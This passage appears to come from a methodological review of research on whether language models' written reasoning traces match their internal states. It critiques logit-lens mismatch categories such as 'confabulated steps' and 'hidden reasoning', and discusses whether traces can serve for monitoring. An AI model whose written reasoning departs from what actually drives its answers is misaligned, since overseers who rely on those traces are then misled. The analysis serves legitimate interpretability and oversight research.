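Li, Yang and colleagues also compared text with activations directly, though not for functional labels. After each step they used the logit lens, which takes activations from a layer and applies the calculation that the model normally uses at the end to choose its next token. This gave them a probability for the correct answer, and they counted the model as committed if it was above 0.3. A program separately checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. Across nine open models and seven sets of problems, the two agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five types, which can overlap:

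| Type | What the program looks for | Share of mismatches found |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | A mismatch during which the probability changes by less than 0.02 | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | A large change in probability, but no change in whether the text has given the answer | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | A high-confidence disagreement between the probability and the text | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | Several mismatches in a row that end without a stated correction | 5.2% |
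| Premature convergence | Commitment at least two steps before the text gives the answer | 1.4% |

Three annotator models then assigned the same five types to 300 cases by reading the traces. They agreed well with one another (Gwet's AC1 of 0.78), but their majority label matched the program's label in only 24% of cases. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that text written after the model has committed looks like ordinary reasoning to a reader.

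The agreement among the annotators is less impressive than the AC1 of 0.78 suggests, since Fleiss' kappa was 0.36. Both statistics correct for chance agreement, but AC1 assumes much less of it when one label dominates, and 82% of the annotators' labels here were Premature convergence. The reported figures imply chance agreement of about 8% under AC1 and about 68% under Fleiss' kappa.

The 24% is also hard to interpret. The annotators gave each case one label, while the program's main counts are of individual steps. A trace in which the model commits early often contains several steps where the probability barely moves, so Premature convergence and Confabulated steps can both be correct. If the five types were equally common in the sample, an annotator that always chose Premature convergence would match 20% of the labels. The types also depend on an internal probability that isn't visible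 in the text. The paper's main text says the annotators received only the trace, but an appendix says they also received summary signals from the program's analysis. Nobody asked them what each segment was doing, so the 24% doesn't measure the accuracy of labels such as Verify.

The program's labels aren't ground truth either. The program tracks only the correct answer, so it counts a model committed to a wrong answer as uncommitted. The logit lens can also miss what the text already shows. In one trace, the model derived a lower bound of (1+1+1+1)² = 16, but the lens gave the answer 16 a probability of 0.00. The probability reached 1.00 at the next sentence, "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." The paper classes this as hidden reasoning, although the reasoning was written out in the trace. Patchscopes, another method for reading activations, agreed with the lens on only about 75% of steps.

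The name "confabulated steps" suggests that the model is padding its answer after it has settled on it, but the program requires only a mismatch and a nearly constant probability. The researchers examined 314 cases with such steps and did find high probabilities, averaging 0.85. The committed answer never changed during the steps, which they take as evidence that no real checking took place. But the way they selected the steps almost guarantees this result, because a check that found an error would probably have moved the probability, and the program would then not have counted it as a confabulated step.

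In the trace about multiples of 6, the text gives the answer 8 in its second sentence. If the model's internal answer stays 8, the text and the activations agree from then on, so none of the checking that follows could count as a confabulated step, even if it were decorative. The 58% is therefore not an estimate of how many checks are decorative.

The paper's experiments on the final answer are more useful. Replacing a confabulated step with text from another trace changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Replacing a neighbouring step or a random one lowered accuracy by about two points, so the confabulated steps mattered less, but no single step mattered much. When the researchers cut the trace short and asked for an answer, accuracy was 2.8 points higher if they cut at a confabulated step than at a neighbouring one. This difference came mainly from tasks with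 simple answers, such as logic puzzles. It disappeared on the mathematics problems and the graduate-level science questions, whose traces are more like those in most labelling studies.

### The objection to reading traces as thoughts

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues reject the idea that traces record thinking. Training that rewards only correct answers reinforces any text that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not the text describes how the model reached that answer. If the text resembles a person thinking aloud, readers may trust it too much. This objection applies directly to labels such as Explore, Monitor and Verify, which Schoenfeld devised to describe people.

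Members of the same group also found experimental evidence by training small models to solve mazes with traces shuffled across the training set, so that each problem came with an unrelated trace. These models did about as well as models trained on the correct traces, and sometimes better, so the benefit of the traces evidently didn't come from their meaning. A small model trained only on mazes is very different from a large one that writes in English, but the result shows that intermediate text can be useful without being a sound argument.

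A trace can still affect what the model writes next, because the model uses its earlier text as input for each new token. Li, Yang and colleagues tested five models and found that accuracy averaged 27.0% when the models answered directly and 68.6% when they wrote out their reasoning first. Kambhampati and colleagues don't dispute that such gains occur, but they do dispute the usual explanation for them.

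A functional label can also be useful without any assumption about the model's thoughts. A historian can classify a passage in a letter as an apology without knowing whether the writer was sorry. Similarly, "6×8 = 48 and 6×9 = 54" is a check because the text presents it as one. Such labels are enough to find statements to grade, compare how two models write, or choose passages for a probe. They can also help with monitoring. If steps that receive favourable comments are more often correct, a developer can use the comments as a warning sign without assuming that they report an inner judgement. The developer would have to measure this relationship again for each new source model, because it may not hold.

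The objection applies more strongly to how researchers describe their results. Labels can show that more of model A's text than model B's reads as checking, but they can't establish alone that model A checks its work more. The difference matters to a developer who wants to shorten traces by removing passages labelled Verify. Some of those passages may have no effect on the answer, while others may be the only place where the model catches a mistake. The developer can tell which are which only by removing them and measuring how often the answers change.
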